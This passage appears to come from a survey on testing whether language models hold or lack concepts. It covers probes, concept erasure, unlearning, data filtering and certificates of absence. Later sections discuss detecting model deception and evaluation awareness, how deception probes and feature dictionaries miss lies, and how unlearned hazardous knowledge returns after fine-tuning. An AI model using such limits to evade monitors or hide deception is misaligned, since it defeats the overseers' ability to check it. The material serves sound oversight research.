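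Six wrong answers are also weaker evidence of ignorance than they seem. If the most probable answer is wrong but random sampling produces the right one a tenth of the time, all five samples will be wrong with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. Gekhman and colleagues showed that even 1,000 samples can miss an answer that a probe finds.

The group with no correct answers also mixes two faults. A model may have no information about Greenland's national animal, or it may have learned a false answer, which would be a misrepresentation. Six different wrong answers suggest guessing. Answering "lion" six times could reflect a learned falsehood, but it could also be a habitual guess, because the lion is the national animal of so many countries. An examiner could ask the same question about other obscure places. If the model answers "lion" for all of them, it is probably guessing. The labels alone don't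 establish the cause, as with the decision tree for questions about images.

### Confident errors

A model's confidence may not be enough to show whether an error comes from ignorance or from a false fact, even if we expect ignorance to produce hesitant errors and false facts to produce confident ones. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested whether models also make confident errors on questions they can answer. Restricting the test to these questions rules out most cases where the model is confident because it has learned something false.

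They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the confident side of the threshold. *HACK* repeated the measurement with prompts that human raters had judged neutral and found 9% to 43%.

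The same questions tend to produce confident errors under different prompts, so these errors don't look like noise around the confidence threshold. For Llama on Natural Questions, with confidence measured by probability, the sets of confident errors from two prompts overlapped by 25.7% on average, compared with 5.1% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning seems to make confidence even less informative. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

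When a model confidently gets a question wrong that it can answer correctly under another prompt, it may have represented the correct answer without using it, or it may never have formed that answer under the new prompt. The output could be "Arctic fox" whether the model computed "polar bear" and overrode it or the new wording prevented the lookup.

### Signals for unfamiliar names

Some models have an internal signal for unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched published sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group but not the other. One feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine",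 and another to the names of real players, films and songs.

These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smaller model, it refused nearly every question and even declined to discuss a famous player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to describe.

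Other models have a similar signal and hardly ever refuse. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Linear probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in every model, with an AUC of at least 0.99. Yet of the models' 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, only two were refusals and one was hedged. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model can't tell an invented athlete from a famous one.

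*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended the work to twelve models, of which only Gemma-4-12B refused without intervention. Pushing its activations along a single familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known people from 24% to 100%, and pushing them the other way cut refusals about unknown people from 73% to zero. Recognising a name and declining to answer are therefore separate steps, and a model can learn the first during training without learning the second.

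A model can also recognise a name while knowing little about the person. Probes scored about the same on the smallest and largest Polish models. Under strict marking, however, the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five of its answers, while the largest described 19. Under lenient marking, the counts were six and 33.

Tests that use outputs alone can measure how often a model admits ignorance. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. Fourteen models scored between 0.31 and 0.81 on a scale that rewards restraint and well-judged confidence. Şenol and colleagues state that the scale doesn't measure internal knowledge. A low score is equally consistent with a model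 that has no signal for gaps in its knowledge and with the Polish models.

### Two routes to one junction

The tests so far have looked at single questions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with a single world. The test uses an idea from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in the theory of computation. Two situations count as the same if exactly the same sequences of moves are possible in both, and as different otherwise.

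An example map has three junctions, A, B and C, in a line from west to east. A one-way street runs east from A to B, and a two-way street joins B and C. A one-way road leaves C to the north and loops back to A. A model learns to predict the next legal turn from lists of turns alone, all starting at A.

| Turns so far | Junction reached | Legal next turn | Could the car go east twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
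| East | B | East | No |
| East, east, west | B | East | No |
| East, east, north | A | East | Yes |

Suppose the model's predictions treat both roads out of C as leading to A. It predicts the next turn correctly after all three routes, because east is the only option each time. But after "east, east, west" it also allows two turns east, which is impossible from B. The model therefore fails to distinguish the second and third routes, which end at different junctions. It also wrongly distinguishes the first and second routes, which both end at B.

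Vafa and colleagues define a score for each fault. *Distinction recall* takes the shortest continuations that are possible from one junction but not the other, and measures the share that the model allows after a route to the first but not after a route to the second. Only one such continuation, "east, east", is possible from A but not from B. The model allows it after both the second and third routes, so its recall for that pair is zero. *Compression* compares two routes to the same place and scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. The first and second routes score 0. A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

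Checking only whether the next move is legal can miss faults like these completely. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Their main experiment used Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and trips based on taxi records. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for shortest routes, shortest routes with random variations to imitate traffic, and random walks.

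| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with variations | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The low recall in the first two rows is hard to interpret. A model with a perfect map could still give almost no probability to a legal turn that lengthens the trip, because its training routes contained no such turns, and this would count as a missed distinction. Random walks include every legal turn, so the last row is the fairer test. The model trained on them separates different places almost perfectly, but half the time it treats two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

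Lost information can't explain a false distinction, because the model must be receiving any difference it reacts to. Here a probe could read the current intersection 99% of the time. More likely, the model's predictions also depend on the route taken, when only the current position and the destination should matter.

These faults mattered when the researchers forced the models to take detours. The model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of trips without detours, 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, and 8% when that chance was 10%. The model trained on random walks still completed 74% of trips when the chance was 75%. Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello networks that did similarly well on the older checks. The one trained on synthetic games also did well on the new tests, but the one trained on championship games failed to group most pairs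 of openings that led to the same board.

### Teaching a model something new

Another way to look for a concept is to teach the model something that depends on it and count how many examples or training steps it needs. Suppose junction B has a café. We train the model on three labelled routes, one ending at each junction, and then ask about routes it hasn't seen. If it already has a variable for the current junction, it only has to attach "café" to one value of that variable, and three examples may be enough. Without such a variable, it would have to learn the answer route by route, and there are 200 different routes of 20 turns from A. If it gets nearly all of them right after three examples, it probably had the map already, because three examples can't have taught it the map. Researchers use the same reasoning after trying to erase a concept, when they check whether the model relearns it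 faster than it would if the concept were gone.

Fast learning should be compared with that of an untrained copy of the network. Even an untrained network can quickly learn to label routes whose last turn is west, because that is visible in the input. If the trained model does much better, it may still have had only the ingredients of the concept, as Qwen3.5-27B seems to have had before it learned to count coloured blocks. Ferrando and colleagues have more direct evidence that a concept was present before the new training. They found their "unknown" feature in the base model, and the same feature controls refusals in the chat model, so chat training apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

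In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turn teaching into a systematic test. They give each situation a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on a few examples, and repeat this with many labellings. One score measures whether the model gives the same label to inputs in the same situation, and the other whether it gives different labels to inputs in different situations. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect.

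A transformer trained on Othello game records scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike, against 0.708 for an untrained copy. For telling different boards apart, it scored 0.624, worse than the untrained copy's 0.843. This seems to be because models trained to predict moves tend to group boards with the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained such a model to draw the whole board, it often produced boards with discs in the wrong places but exactly the right legal moves.

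Their best-known result concerns planets. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it to output the force on each planet. Newton's law makes the size of that force

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training examples, the predictions were poor. The researchers also trained it on the forces in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. They got a different and meaningless one for each sample of systems, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

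Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules instead of one law. The results across solar systems may have a simpler explanation, though. The network's inputs may have contained little information about a planet's mass, and no network could compute the force without it. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, which is $Gm_2/r^2$, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit. A heavier planet pulls its sun further, so the sun's recorded position could reveal the planet's mass. But the network received positions in steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Jupiter moves our Sun by only about 0.005 times that distance either way. The comparison model was given the masses, so it didn't have this problem. This explanation doesn't cover the failure on our own solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed and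 the training examples show how strong the forces on it are.

Slow learning is weak evidence that a model lacks a variable, even when the input contains everything needed. Training may pick up an easier cue that happens to fit the few examples. The labels may divide cases differently from the model's own variables, as "black" and "white" did for the first probes of Othello-GPT. Or the model may have the variable in a layer or form that brief training is slow to connect to the new output. Othello-GPT tracks the board, even though new lessons about boards generalise poorly in that game. Before concluding anything from the planets, an examiner could run a positive control by teaching the same network, with the same number of examples, to output each planet's distance from its sun, which follows directly from the positions it reads. If the network learns that slowly too, the lesson was too short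 to show whether it represents Newton's law.

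## Models built without a concept, or with one erased

A positive control checks that a test can find a concept the model has. An examiner also needs a negative control, which checks that the test does not find the concept in a model that lacks it. Researchers have made such models by keeping a subject out of the training text, or by erasing a concept from a network that had already learned it. Examiners can never be quite certain that the concept is absent, but these models are the closest thing they have to a known answer for checking a detection method.

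### Language models that stop at a date

A model trained only on text from before a certain year shouldn't know about anything later. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1931.

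Luo and colleagues built a test from 2,344 events in Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. They first measured each model's surprisal (how improbable the text is under the model) for a description of each event and its year. For the historical models, surprisal began to rise around the cutoff and reached a higher level after it. Surprisal stayed flat for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data covers the whole period.

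They also asked the models to explain and date 1,744 of the events. The chat version of Talkie got 34.5% of the events before its cutoff fully right and almost none of the later ones. The best version of TypewriterLM got 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of the later ones. TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, scored zero on both. Its zero on later events is not evidence that its training text was free of material from after the cutoff, because it did just as badly on events it could have read about.

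Some later knowledge leaked into these models. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's answers, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running serials. The later volumes passed the filter because the catalogue gave the year each series began. They also report that Talkie can name the US president of 1936.

### A corpus that was meant to end in 1840

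In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) attempted the same for Classical Chinese, with a cutoff in 1840. The open collections of old Chinese books give no dates, so Liu first used a rule that assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The rule also matched people's names, so it assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained some twentieth-century writing, but only about 1.5% of it came from the Qing dynasty, which took power in 1644, so apart from the stray late texts it ended two centuries before the intended cutoff.

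Liu exposed the problem with a prompt that listed the Qing reign names in order, up to the one current in 1840. The model's top prediction for the next character was the first character of the name of the following reign, which began in 1851.

To repair the corpus, Liu had a language model date 9,643 books from their titles, categories and opening characters. Liu then dropped suspicious books and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars. Liu included another 5,291 books, from the Buddhist and Daoist canons, without dating them individually. After removing duplicates, Liu trained a new model with 983 million parameters on the remaining 12,262 books, and it ranked the telltale character 203rd.

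Liu searched the new corpus for signs of late writing other than the names that the rules had deleted, because searching for those names would show only that the rules had run. At least four whole books appeared to date from after 1840. Two more books had closing notes from 1914 and 1921, and a medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Liu's main test of the model used a history of the Qing court, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that covers 1645 to 1911 year by year. For each period, Liu divided the number of bits per character that the model needed to predict the text by the number that a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, needed. This relative surprise was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, so it rose by a factor of

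$$\frac{1.326}{0.958} \approx 1.38,$$

with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.44. Four modern general-purpose models gave factors between 0.99 and 1.01.

Relative surprise rose gradually, from 0.95 for the 1790s to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.10 for the 1830s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s. The rise began before 1840 because the court chronicles that dominate the corpus's Qing material stop in 1820, and the court did not compile those for the next reign until 1856. The model's knowledge therefore thins out from about 1820, regardless of the date in its name.

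Liu also trained smaller models to see what affects the measure. Adding later court records and books to the corpus lowered the factor from 1.33 to 1.16. Models trained with and without these additions stayed within 2% of each other in every decade before the 1820s, when the added records begin. The measure thus tracks how much of a period's record was in a model's training data, which makes it poorly suited to finding small leaks. Even an older model whose training data included the test history itself had a factor of 1.09.

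None of Liu's tests on the model would have detected the late material left in the corpus. The four late books make up only 0.05% of the corpus, and the model's general lack of knowledge about the period hides their effect. A test on the courtesy names of historical people couldn't even detect the added court records, which seldom mention such names. The smaller models scored 0.34 both with and without the records.

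This weakens any argument that a model lacks a concept because its training data lacked it. The concept's absence from the data needs its own evidence. A dataset's description isn't enough, and neither is a test that finds no trace of the concept in the model, unless the same test has caught a leak of similar size. Liu describes the corpus only as selected and cleaned for an 1840 cutoff, which seems the right standard for describing such data.

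Even a clean corpus would establish only what a model hasn't read. Liu prompted both models with "The fire-wheel carriage is", which uses a mid-nineteenth-century word for the train. The contaminated model continued "what is now called a train". The repaired one wrote "so named because it has the force of fire", apparently inferring a meaning from the word's parts. A model can't infer the date of a future battle this way, but it might well piece together a general concept from older ones.

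A pair of models that differ by one known body of text is a safer check on a detection method than a single model with a supposed gap. Liu got such a pair by accident when an early build left out the records of two reigns, from 1821 to 1861. Surprise was 5% to 10% higher in the model without those records for text from the 1820s to 1850s, and almost the same in both models for every other decade.

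### Filtering out a subject

The same approach can remove a topic instead of a period. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some models. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

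O'Brien and colleagues then needed questions that a model without the knowledge would fail. The usual multiple-choice benchmark was unsuitable, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and showed no clear loss of general ability.

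A model with a low score might still have hidden knowledge, so the researchers tried to bring it out by training the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as much as models given existing safeguards after training.

But the filtered models could use the missing knowledge once someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the models still had enough language and general biology to represent those facts after reading an abstract. An examiner who tested the models only without the abstracts would have found the gap but overestimated how much it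 prevented them from doing.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing false biology to the training text, to give the models false beliefs rather than just leave them ignorant. They hoped this would protect the models better than filtering alone, but it didn't, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing from the wording of the questions, and were too disconnected to implant a coherent false belief. A score on a test of true facts is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model has learned a false belief.

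Filters also remove harmless text and miss some unwanted text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites evidence that unwanted tokens often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards good text. *DETER* (2026) warns that a model can learn about a subject despite sophisticated filtering. It proposes using the original training to teach the model to predict text on the subject badly. At every model size tested, this more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning compared with filtering alone.

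### What a linear eraser guarantees

Researchers can also erase a concept from a trained model's activations, for example to stop a hiring tool from using gender. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", gives an exact condition for success against linear readers. Let $X$ be the internal state and $Y$ the concept. No linear reader can beat the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if

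$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Y = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every value } i.$$

In words, the average state must be the same for every value of the concept. This is enough because the loss is convex, so the average loss of any linear reader $b + WX$ on a class is at least its loss on that class's average state. If all classes share one average state, the reader's output at that state is $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ for every class, so the reader does no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight in the direction of the difference improves the reader's log score. The exclusive-or of two coin flips meets the condition without any erasing, since the average state is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ whether the flips match or differ.

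LEACE makes the average activations equal across the concept's values, with the smallest possible change to the activations. It rescales the activations to vary equally in every direction, removes the directions correlated with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a concept with two values. To erase a concept throughout a network, researchers apply the procedure at each layer in turn.

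A nonlinear reader may still recover an erased concept completely. Suppose the state is a single number $h$, which is equally likely to be $-1$ or $1$ for a red lamp and equally likely to be $-3$ or $3$ for a green lamp. Both classes average zero, so linear readers have no usable information. But $h^2$ is always 1 for red and 9 for green, so a reader that squares the state is right every time.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that the guarantee doesn't extend to the AUC, which depends on how a probe ranks pairs of examples. Suppose $h$ is always 0 for red examples, and for green ones it is 3 a quarter of the time and $-1$ otherwise. Both classes again average zero, but a linear probe that scores each example by $-h$ ranks green above red in 75% of pairs, for an AUC of 0.75. An examiner who expected 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the erasure had failed.

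Erased activations are a good test of a probing method because erasure should guarantee that no linear probe beats a constant guess on log score. If one does, something is wrong. Perhaps the probe memorised its examples, or the new data have different averages from the data used to fit the eraser. This guarantee could support a formal certificate that a concept is absent, but only for linear probes.

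### What it costs to stop every reader

To defeat nonlinear readers too, the erased state must be statistically independent of the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out how much other information can survive. Write $\tilde X = f(X)$ for the erased state, $I$ for mutual information and $H$ for uncertainty in bits. The eraser sees only $X$, so once we know $X$, learning $Y$ tells us nothing more about $\tilde X$. Therefore

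$$I(\tilde X; X) = I(\tilde X; Y) + I(\tilde X; X \mid Y).$$

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The second can't exceed $H(X \mid Y)$, the uncertainty about the state that remains once we know the concept. If the state has eight equally likely values, four for red and four for green, it contains 3 bits, and at most 2 can survive perfect erasure. An eraser that keeps 2.5 bits must keep at least half a bit about the colour. The result assumes finitely many states, and for some datasets no eraser can reach the limit.

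Erasing even one bit can remove information that another task needs. Suppose half the people in a dataset are women and half are men, and 90% of the women are nurses while 90% of the men are surgeons. Profession alone then gives 0.53 bits of information about gender. A state with gender perfectly erased cannot identify everyone's profession, because it would then reveal those 0.53 bits.

Researchers measure this cost on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They take a language model's state for each biography, erase gender and train new classifiers to recover both labels. The methods differ in how they pursue independence:

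- Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep only a limited number of dimensions, chosen so that the whole distribution of states looks the same for women and men.
- Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, transform the states gradually, reducing a general measure of dependence at each step.
- Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce states independent of gender, while a decoder that receives those states and the gender reconstructs the originals.

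The table shows results for the language model BERT. Always guessing the most common label scores 53.5% for gender and 33.5% for profession.

| Eraser | Gender recovered | Profession recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Akbari and colleagues, using profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
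| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The studies used different classifiers, so small differences mean little. Still, much of the accuracy lost on profession in the earlier results seems to have come from the erasers and not from any unavoidable link between gender and profession. The loss also depends on the language model. Akbari and colleagues lost much less accuracy on profession when they erased gender from the states of a DeepSeek model, which they attribute to more capable models separating the two more cleanly.

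Akbari and colleagues also found that earlier nonlinear methods left gender or race recoverable at 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing. Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder reconstructs every state perfectly and the encoder's output is exactly independent of the concept, no probe can recover the concept and all other information survives. But the proof also assumes that the other information is independent of the concept, and training on finite data may not achieve perfect reconstruction or exact independence. For any actual nonlinear eraser, the evidence that the concept is gone is still that the probes people tried have failed to recover it.

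### How quickly removed knowledge returns

*Machine unlearning* changes a trained model's weights to remove particular knowledge. If the model still represents that knowledge but no longer uses it to answer, this is *suppression*. Retraining the model can help distinguish suppression from removal.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives an example of suppression. The researchers edited models to stop them from completing a secret phrase, then trained them on the secret again. It came back after one to three training steps, depending on which part of the network they had edited. This fast recovery alone would be weak evidence of suppression, since the training text contained the secret and a model might learn a short phrase quickly. The stronger evidence is that a probe had read the secret perfectly from the edited model throughout.

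A stricter test is to retrain the model on text that doesn't contain the answers. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a Llama model unlearn a set of facts, then retrained it on 10% or 30% of them. It also recovered much of the rest. In most of the models, even harmless retraining brought back some of those other facts. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge and regained some of it after training on general-purpose text. If a fact returns after training on text that neither contains nor implies it, the fact must have survived in the weights.

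O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with suppression methods, including *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. When they trained the models further on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Adding circuit breaking to filtered models kept them from using a biology passage in the prompt, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

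A model may still hold knowledge that retraining fails to restore. In the experiment with the secret phrase, training on background text didn't restore the phrase, although the probe could still read it. When the retraining text does contain the answers, the unlearned model should be compared with a model trained from scratch without them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets the same standard for harmless text. If the unlearned model recovers the material faster than that model learns it, it probably kept part of it.

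*UNO* (2025) made this comparison with image generators. Every unlearned model recovered more of the forgotten class than the model that had never seen it when the images were photographs of faces, but less when they were handwritten digits. An unlearned model can't hold less information about a digit than one that never saw it, so some other effect of the unlearning must have hindered relearning. Such an effect could also explain part of the gain in *DETER*, where filtered models that were also trained to predict a subject badly resisted fine-tuning more than models with filtering alone. Alternatively, the filtered models may have picked up traces of the subject that the extra training removed.

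General damage can also look like successful removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of a Llama model after attempts at unlearning. For two methods that had changed the model mainly on the target subjects, accuracy on those subjects recovered by 27 and 30 percentage points after modest retraining. Other versions seemed to resist relearning only because the unlearning had damaged the whole model. Tests that treat slow relearning as evidence of removal therefore also need a positive control, such as checking whether the model can still learn something unrelated.

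## What an overseer could certify

Suppose a regulator wants written assurance that a model has no concept of being tested. "We searched and found nothing" isn't enough, because a poor search also finds nothing. A certificate of absence that an examiner could honestly sign would read something like this:

> No reader in class $R$, trained on $n$ examples from distribution $D$, reads concept $C$ at layers $L$ with accuracy more than $\varepsilon$ above chance.

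The examiner's evidence doesn't support the summary "the model doesn't represent $C$", or any other summary that drops even one of the terms.

### Why the claim needs every term

If a certificate doesn't state the class of readers $R$, it covers all possible readers, and the injectivity theorem makes it false for nearly any concept that the input text determines. A certificate that states $R$ covers that class and any smaller class inside it, since Xu and colleagues prove that adding readers to a class never makes its best prediction worse. It doesn't cover readers outside $R$, so a nonlinear reader might still find a concept that is certified only against linear readers. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can detect every kind of hidden structure.

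The claim that no reader in class $R$ succeeds also covers readers that nobody trained. This claim is reasonable for linear readers with a convex loss, because training can find the best one for the training examples. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to find the best one, so an examiner who used neural probes should name the training procedure and claim only that it produced no successful reader.

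If a certificate leaves out $n$, the number of examples, an overseer can't tell how thorough the search was, since almost any probe fails with ten examples. Xu and colleagues' bound on the error of an estimate also depends on how flexible the probes are, so an examiner who moves from linear probes to neural networks generally needs more examples to support the same claim. A developer with a million labelled conversations may succeed where an auditor with 400 failed, without making the auditor's certificate false.

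The choice of $D$ alone can decide the result. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a game in which a model's instructions contain a secret bit and the model answers with a single token. If a probe's training examples are all honest, the secret and the answer always agree, so the probe could learn either one. It may then fail when the model lies, and an examiner could wrongly conclude that the truth had disappeared from the activations. A probe fitted on both honest and deceptive examples recovered the secret with an AUC of 1.000. The paper cautions that this probe may be reading a leftover copy of the instructions, and that an overseer may have no labelled lies from a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

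A probe's accuracy can also change from layer to layer, so the certificate needs $L$, which should list token positions as well as layers. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of language models partway through the network and trained linear probes to detect the change. In one model, the probe was 75.0% accurate at the first layer tested, but probes at every deeper layer tested made no errors on new examples.

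The term $C$ should refer to a set of labelled examples, not just a word. On Othello-GPT, probes for "black" failed, while probes for "mine" succeeded. A probe can also appear to succeed by detecting a different concept from the one intended. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, tested existing deception probes on harmless falsehoods, such as sarcasm, the views of a "medieval peasant", and lines that the model recited as an actor. The probes often fired anyway. They may have detected something closer to "false statement" than to "intent to deceive", in which case a null result from them would also be about false statements.

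Finally, $\varepsilon$ can't be zero, because no finite test can exclude an arbitrarily small effect. Even a small $\varepsilon$ leaves more room than it seems to. On a balanced test, a reader that is perfect on a fraction $f$ of inputs and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of

$$f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac12 + \frac f2,$$

so a certificate with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ is compatible with a concept that is perfectly readable in 4% of inputs. For "being tested", those could be the inputs that matter.

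The choice of score can be just as misleading. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979, close to the maximum of 1, for a probe that detects falsified claims by AI agents. But the probe caught 56.8% of cases when the researchers set the threshold to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when they set it to give false alarms on 1%.

### Ranking the evidence

Probes are only one source of evidence for a certificate. The table lists five, roughly from strongest to weakest.

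| Evidence | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact collision | Any reader telling these two inputs apart from this state | Other pairs, and other routes into the system |
| Erasure guarantee | Every reader in a stated class | Stronger readers, different data, and places where nobody applied the eraser |
| Audited training corpus | Learning the concept directly from that text, within the audit's own error | Building the concept from others, or reading it in a prompt |
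| Bounded null from probes | Readers like those tried, down to the weakest signal they can detect | Weaker signals and other forms of storage |
| Missing dictionary feature | A matching entry in one dictionary | Almost everything else |

A collision comes first because it is the only certificate that covers every reader. It also holds whether or not the model cooperates, but each collision covers only one pair of inputs.

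A linear eraser such as LEACE guarantees that no linear reader can recover the erased concept, but only from the activations it changes and on data like those used to fit it. Editing weights gives no such guarantee. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) edited a model's weights to clear a set of directions linked to broadly harmful behaviour. The behaviour survived, and about 97% of the pattern behind it formed again inside the cleared directions.

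The order of the next two is debatable. A corpus audit doesn't depend on how a model would store the concept. But a careless audit, like the first attempt to end a Chinese corpus at 1840, is weaker evidence than a probe search with good controls.

A missing dictionary feature is clearly the weakest evidence that a model cannot represent something. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, notes that no theorem guarantees a complete set of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. Labelled features can also fail to activate when they should. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that most deception-related features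 did not activate while models were plainly lying.

### The weakest thing a search can find

A null result should be reported with an upper limit on the size of the effect. A probe that scores 52% on 400 balanced examples is not significantly different from chance, but the same would be true in a much worse experiment. An equivalence test measures how large the effect could still be, and for this probe the 95% upper limit is about 6 points above chance.

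That bound concerns only the probe that the examiner trained. To learn what the whole method would miss, the examiner needs positive controls. Some occur naturally, like the London boroughs that Claude could list. Others can be planted at a chosen strength. For a linear probe, the examiner could pick a random direction, shift half the activations along it by a distance $a$, and train the probe to tell which half is which. If the activations otherwise vary along that direction like a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and their other coordinates carry no clue, the best possible accuracy is

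$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. A shift as large as $s$ gives 69%. A shift a tenth as large gives 52%, which takes about 4,900 test examples to tell reliably from guessing. The examiner lowers $a$ until the method stops finding the planted concept, and reports that *detection limit* alongside the null result. This control applies only to concepts stored along a direction. A concept stored as an exclusive-or needs a planted exclusive-or.

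Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how high a detection limit can be. Their method looks for properties of questions on which a language model fails unusually often. In a test built to be hard in a known way, it confirmed that errors were far more common when an answer took three table lookups instead of one (65% against 7.5%). It confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks. They then simulated audits of the same size, each with one real pattern planted in it. When errors were 10 percentage points more common in one group of questions, the method confirmed the pattern in 3.7% of simulations for one benchmark and 1.5% for the other. To confirm it in 80% of simulations, the method needed differences of about 36 and 46 points. The lack of confirmed patterns on the benchmarks therefore did not rule out quite large ones.

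Testing many concepts at once further raises the smallest effect an audit can reliably detect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of biases that models don't mention in their reasoning, tested roughly 30 to 190 concepts per model and tightened its significance threshold to match. It also analysed the smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting. As a rough guide, going from one concept to 100 with the same data makes that effect about one and a half times as large. The 52 biases the audit found averaged only 3.4 percentage points, so an increase of that size could cause an audit to miss many like them.

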